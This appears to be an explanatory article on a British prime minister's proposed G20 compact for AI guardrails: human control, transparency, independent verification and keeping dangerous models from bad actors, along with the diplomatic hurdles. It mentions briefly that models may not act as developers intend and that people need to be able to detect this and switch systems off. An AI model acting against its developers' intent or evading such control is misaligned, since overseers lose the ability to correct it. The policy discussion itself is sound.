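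de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the letter, were careful about their conclusion. They believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but described themselves as "highly uncertain". They did not recommend a treaty in the passages that Burnham read aloud. He connected the warning to the G20 himself, and said that advisers, other leaders and people at the AI companies had also encouraged him to act.

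The proposed compact has four guardrails. The last column suggests what would make each one more than a statement of intent.

| Guardrail | What Burnham proposes | What would give it force |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Agreed conditions under which a developer must stop |
| Transparency | Developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly | A deadline, and a body that receives the reports |
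| Independent verification | Outside experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies | Access that neither a developer nor its government can suspend at will |
| AI for good | AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get the most dangerous models | A definition of bad actors that Washington and Beijing both accept |

The guardrail on human control requires something nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The letter itself says there are no known methods for making a model always act as its developers intend. Governments could still require a company to keep the ability to switch a system off, which is less demanding and easier to inspect.

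Independent verification would build most directly on the institute's experience, but it may also be the hardest to negotiate. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee that listed the gaps in British law, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. Their support would help, but it would mean more if they agreed in advance to let an evaluator publish findings they disliked.

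Keeping models from bad actors could also divide the G20. Burnham spoke of concentrating powerful models in the hands of good actors. Developers of open-weight models cannot control who uses them, so a strict version of this approach would affect Chinese companies and Mistral. It would also worry countries that rely on free models because they cannot afford paid ones.

Burnham has moved quickly to turn these ideas into a text. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. This is the clearest attempt so far to use an institute's standing to influence a global agreement. However, EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes that other governments have yet to accept the compact.

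Britain has not passed the rules it wants others to support. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common safeguards abroad before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. One reason to wait is that a British law alone could lead developers to delay their products in Britain. But Britain would be more persuasive in asking others to accept independent verification if its own testers had a legal right to access models. The government could also use slow negotiations as an excuse to put off legislation.

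The G20 has a major advantage over the institutes' Network and the September coalition because the United States and China both belong to it. But it usually works by consensus, so either country can block a text. The group's ministers issued a statement on national sovereignty in September 2026, and a compact that let foreign experts into American or Chinese laboratories would be hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that principle. Britain could instead propose that each government check its own developers using shared methods and exchange the results. More countries could accept this, but they would again have to trust one another's reports.

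The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement but endorsed the less demanding New Delhi declaration. Burnham needs a more demanding text than New Delhi's that both the United States and China will endorse.

Alex Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks that Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails, but only if the United States and China join. The United States is home to most frontier developers, and Chinese companies make many of the most capable models that anyone can download, so the compact would leave these companies out if their governments did not take part. Krasodomski also co-wrote the March paper on crises, so he knows how slowly governments usually move.
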